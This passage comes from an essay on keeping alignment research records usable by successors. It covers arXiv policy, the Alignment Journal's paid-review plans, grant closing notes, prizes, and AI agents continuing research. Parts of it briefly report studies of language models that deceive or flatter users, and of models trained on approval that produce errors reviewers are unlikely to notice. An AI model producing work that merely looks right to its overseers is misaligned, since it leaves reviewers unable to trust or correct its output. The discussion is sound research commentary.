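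This rule affects the documents that a successor needs most. A statement of an agenda, with the reasons for it and the next steps, is likely to count as a position paper. A reconstruction of someone's scattered posts may count as a survey. A researcher can still post a new theorem directly to arXiv, but may have to publish its motivation elsewhere.

Two later changes to arXiv's rules matter less. Since January 2026, even new authors with a university email address have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, but independent researchers often needed one already. In May, Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their papers contained references invented by a language model. Anyone who uses a model to turn old posts into papers will therefore have to check every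 citation.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are setting up with philanthropic money, may soon offer peer review for theoretical and conceptual papers. Its eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the first paper on attainable utility preservation, and Kosoy. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are on its advisory board.

The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. In one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review is early, against a four-week deadline. Reviewing a 20-page paper in three weeks would earn $600. The founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, reviewing the 107 imaginary papers above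 would cost about $320,000.

One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a public "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, for an extra $300. It is meant to describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and say who should read it. The founders tried this for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, for a total of about $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the wording, though the founders had worried they would. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference.

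A successor could learn from a reviewer abstract which parts of a paper an informed reader doubted. The journal also plans to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default, which may be just as useful, because a successor will then know two or three people outside the originator's circle who have read the work closely. For an independent researcher who works alone, the review might triple or quadruple the number of people who understand the details.

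The discussion between authors and reviewers will be confidential. Under the tentative rules, reviewers may publish their own comments later but not the author's replies. The founders hope that privacy will make people more honest and less defensive, and it may. But Wentworth's reasons for leaving his proofs informal became public because he answered his critics in a comment thread. If he had given the same answer to a reviewer in private, a successor might never have seen it.

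The journal asks for more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". Someone who showed why natural abstractions do not lead to the exponential family could probably submit that. Wentworth's failed attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life would not qualify without an explanation of what went wrong. Many abandoned lines of research end without such an explanation, and the author has little reason to spend another month looking for one.

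Another acceptance criterion makes the journal less useful to successors. An article should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and possible usefulness "to someone at some time" isn't enough. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' attention, but it means the journal will not archive an agenda just for people who might take an interest in it in five years.

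The editors will also decline, without review, agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis. So neither arXiv nor the journal is an obvious place for an ordinary research agenda, and its author will probably still post it on a forum. Good distillations have a better chance, because the journal does not insist on novelty and will accept synthesis that meets its other criteria. The journal normally requires a preprint but makes exceptions for types of paper that the repositories refuse. Someone who writes a careful reconstruction could therefore submit it to the journal first and use the acceptance to get it onto arXiv.

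It is too early to judge the results. In their first announcement, the founders expected submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. In early September the journal was only beginning to invite selected authors, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Web searches found no later announcement and no published article.

### Grant conditions, closing notes and prizes

An independent researcher does the work of writing a clear record and gets little of the benefit. If funders insisted on legible output, as David Krueger has half-seriously suggested, writing up the research would be part of the paid job.

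A funder who wants legible research should expect to lose more research by asking for peer-reviewed publication than by asking for a readable account. Rice's 89 hours are about 5% of a working year of roughly 1,800 hours, while Byrnes expected conference publication to at least halve the research that some people do and share. Both estimates can be right, because a conference paper may need new experiments, several rounds of review and a topic that referees like.

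A grant condition could also strengthen the incentive to produce visible signs of progress, which worried Byrnes, if people started choosing problems they could write up neatly within a year. The condition would be particularly awkward for someone like Wentworth, who thought formalising his ideas too early would have been wasted effort.

An easier condition to meet would be a closing note when the work stops. The author would list the results they still believe, the approaches that failed, and the experiments they left half finished. They would say whether they stopped because the idea was bad or because the money ran out. The note might take a few days to write, and the author could write it even if nothing had worked. It would also suit grants like Alexander Turner's, which backed the researcher rather than the agenda, because the funder would have something to pass on when he changed subject.

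Some authors have done something like this voluntarily, including the Arbital team and, for their old sequence, Kosoy and Appel. But authors who run out of money have to write the note unpaid, so the funder should probably set aside a final payment for it. The funder could also pay a stranger about $500, the low end of the Alignment Journal's proposed review fee, to read the note and try to state the next step. Without that check, some grantees will submit a note that meets the condition but doesn't help anyone. It is unclear whether any alignment funder has tried this.

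Prizes help with a different part of the record, the formal problem statement, because a funder has to write rules that decide who has won. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, set up a €500,000 prize for compressing human knowledge. Entrants can compete for it whether or not they share his view that compression is related to intelligence, because anyone can measure the size of a file. People can also see from a prize that the problem is still open and that they will get the credit for solving it, which Jaffe and Quinn thought mattered a great deal. But a prize would not have rescued Armstrong's synthesis of preferences, since nobody could say what a winning entry would look like.

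### Language models as readers

Soon after *Call For Distillers* appeared, a reader asked when language models would be able to distil the early LessWrong sequences. Another suggested letting GPT-3 try, since even a bad result would teach people to recognise vacuous ideas. Models can now do much of the gathering and reorganising. In recent experiments, they have also continued research from written records, although under unusually favourable conditions.

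In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that fix known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents could measure their progress on benchmarks. Jan Hendrik Kirchner also led the 2022 count of alignment posts and papers.

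Before the research began, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each entry was a short guide to reproducing one method, covering its main idea, when it would and would not help, the design choices that mattered, and a recipe with all the settings. The librarians read the existing entries before adding new ones so they wouldn't repeat each other.

Five research agents then worked on the problem for up to 48 hours. They began each attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of what they had already tried and how it had scored. Each session therefore had to continue from the record, much as a successor would. The record was much better than most people would have the patience to keep. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the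 paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. The agents posted each result to a shared forum along with the code.

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of this system mattered by removing them one at a time in the sycophancy work. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents closed. Without the literature survey, that share fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, and without the shared forum, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. But each result comes from a single run, and the full system's score differed between the two comparisons by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. The survey and the forum probably helped, but it's unclear by how much.

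Continuing earlier work is also easier in this experiment than it is for a person new to a forum sequence. The benchmark defines progress for every session, and because the research sessions all use the same model, each one already has the knowledge its predecessor had but did not write down.

One result even suggests that the originator's ideas may not matter much on problems like these. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by experienced human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. If ideas are this easy to rediscover, a successor loses little when the record of them is bad. But Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research without good benchmarks, and most forum agendas are research of that kind.

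*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that kind of research is harder to hand over to AI. Much of it consists of tasks, such as deciding which research directions to pursue, that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. A model trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

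A good model given all of Wentworth's posts at the end of 2022 could probably have collected his definitions of an abstraction, pointed out that they differed, and found the precise version of the telephone theorem in the comments. It might also have found that his later summary of the theorem left out a case. It could not have learned from them that he had privately come to doubt his claim about the exponential family. A model that was good enough at mathematics might have found a counterexample by itself, so some unwritten failures can be rediscovered by repeating the work.

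Unwritten reasons are a worse problem. A model asked why Wentworth chose one definition over another will probably offer a sensible explanation that fits everything he wrote. Other explanations may fit just as well, and if Wentworth isn't available, nobody can say which is right. Asking a second copy of the model is a weak check because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two independent strangers in the stranger test. A model trained on LessWrong may not count as a stranger at all.

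Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that would help answer these questions. In one, researchers would use the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project to measure how well AI agents could continue it compared with people. The project would have to be too recent for the agents to have learned how it ended. This is very close to a direct test of succession. A version for forum agendas could compare agents that get only the public posts with agents that also get the author's private notes, to show how much the missing material matters.

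The other experiment would condense a large body of research into a few new documents. A separate agent would read only those documents and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the documents would score well if it succeeded. Someone could use the scores to compare rival distillations of the same sequence, as the organisers of the distillation contests could have done. But a high score would show only that a distillation is faithful to the posts. If the posts still contain a claim that the author has privately abandoned, the best distillation will contain it too.

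There seems to be no published trial of either idea on a forum archive. The nearest evidence on how well models find problems in research writing comes from peer review, and the Alignment Journal surveyed that evidence when it planned its own tools. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one AI-written review. Survey respondents later rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the largest advantages. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things a person would catch.

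So models may be most useful to a successor before the original author leaves. A model could read a sequence and list the undefined terms, the definitions that changed, and the promised posts that never appeared. The author could then answer in writing. ICLR, another large conference, has tried something similar with its referees. A model privately pointed out vague or mistaken comments in their reviews, and 27% of the referees who got this feedback revised their reviews. The AAAI reviews cost less than a dollar a paper, so the main requirement would be the author's time.
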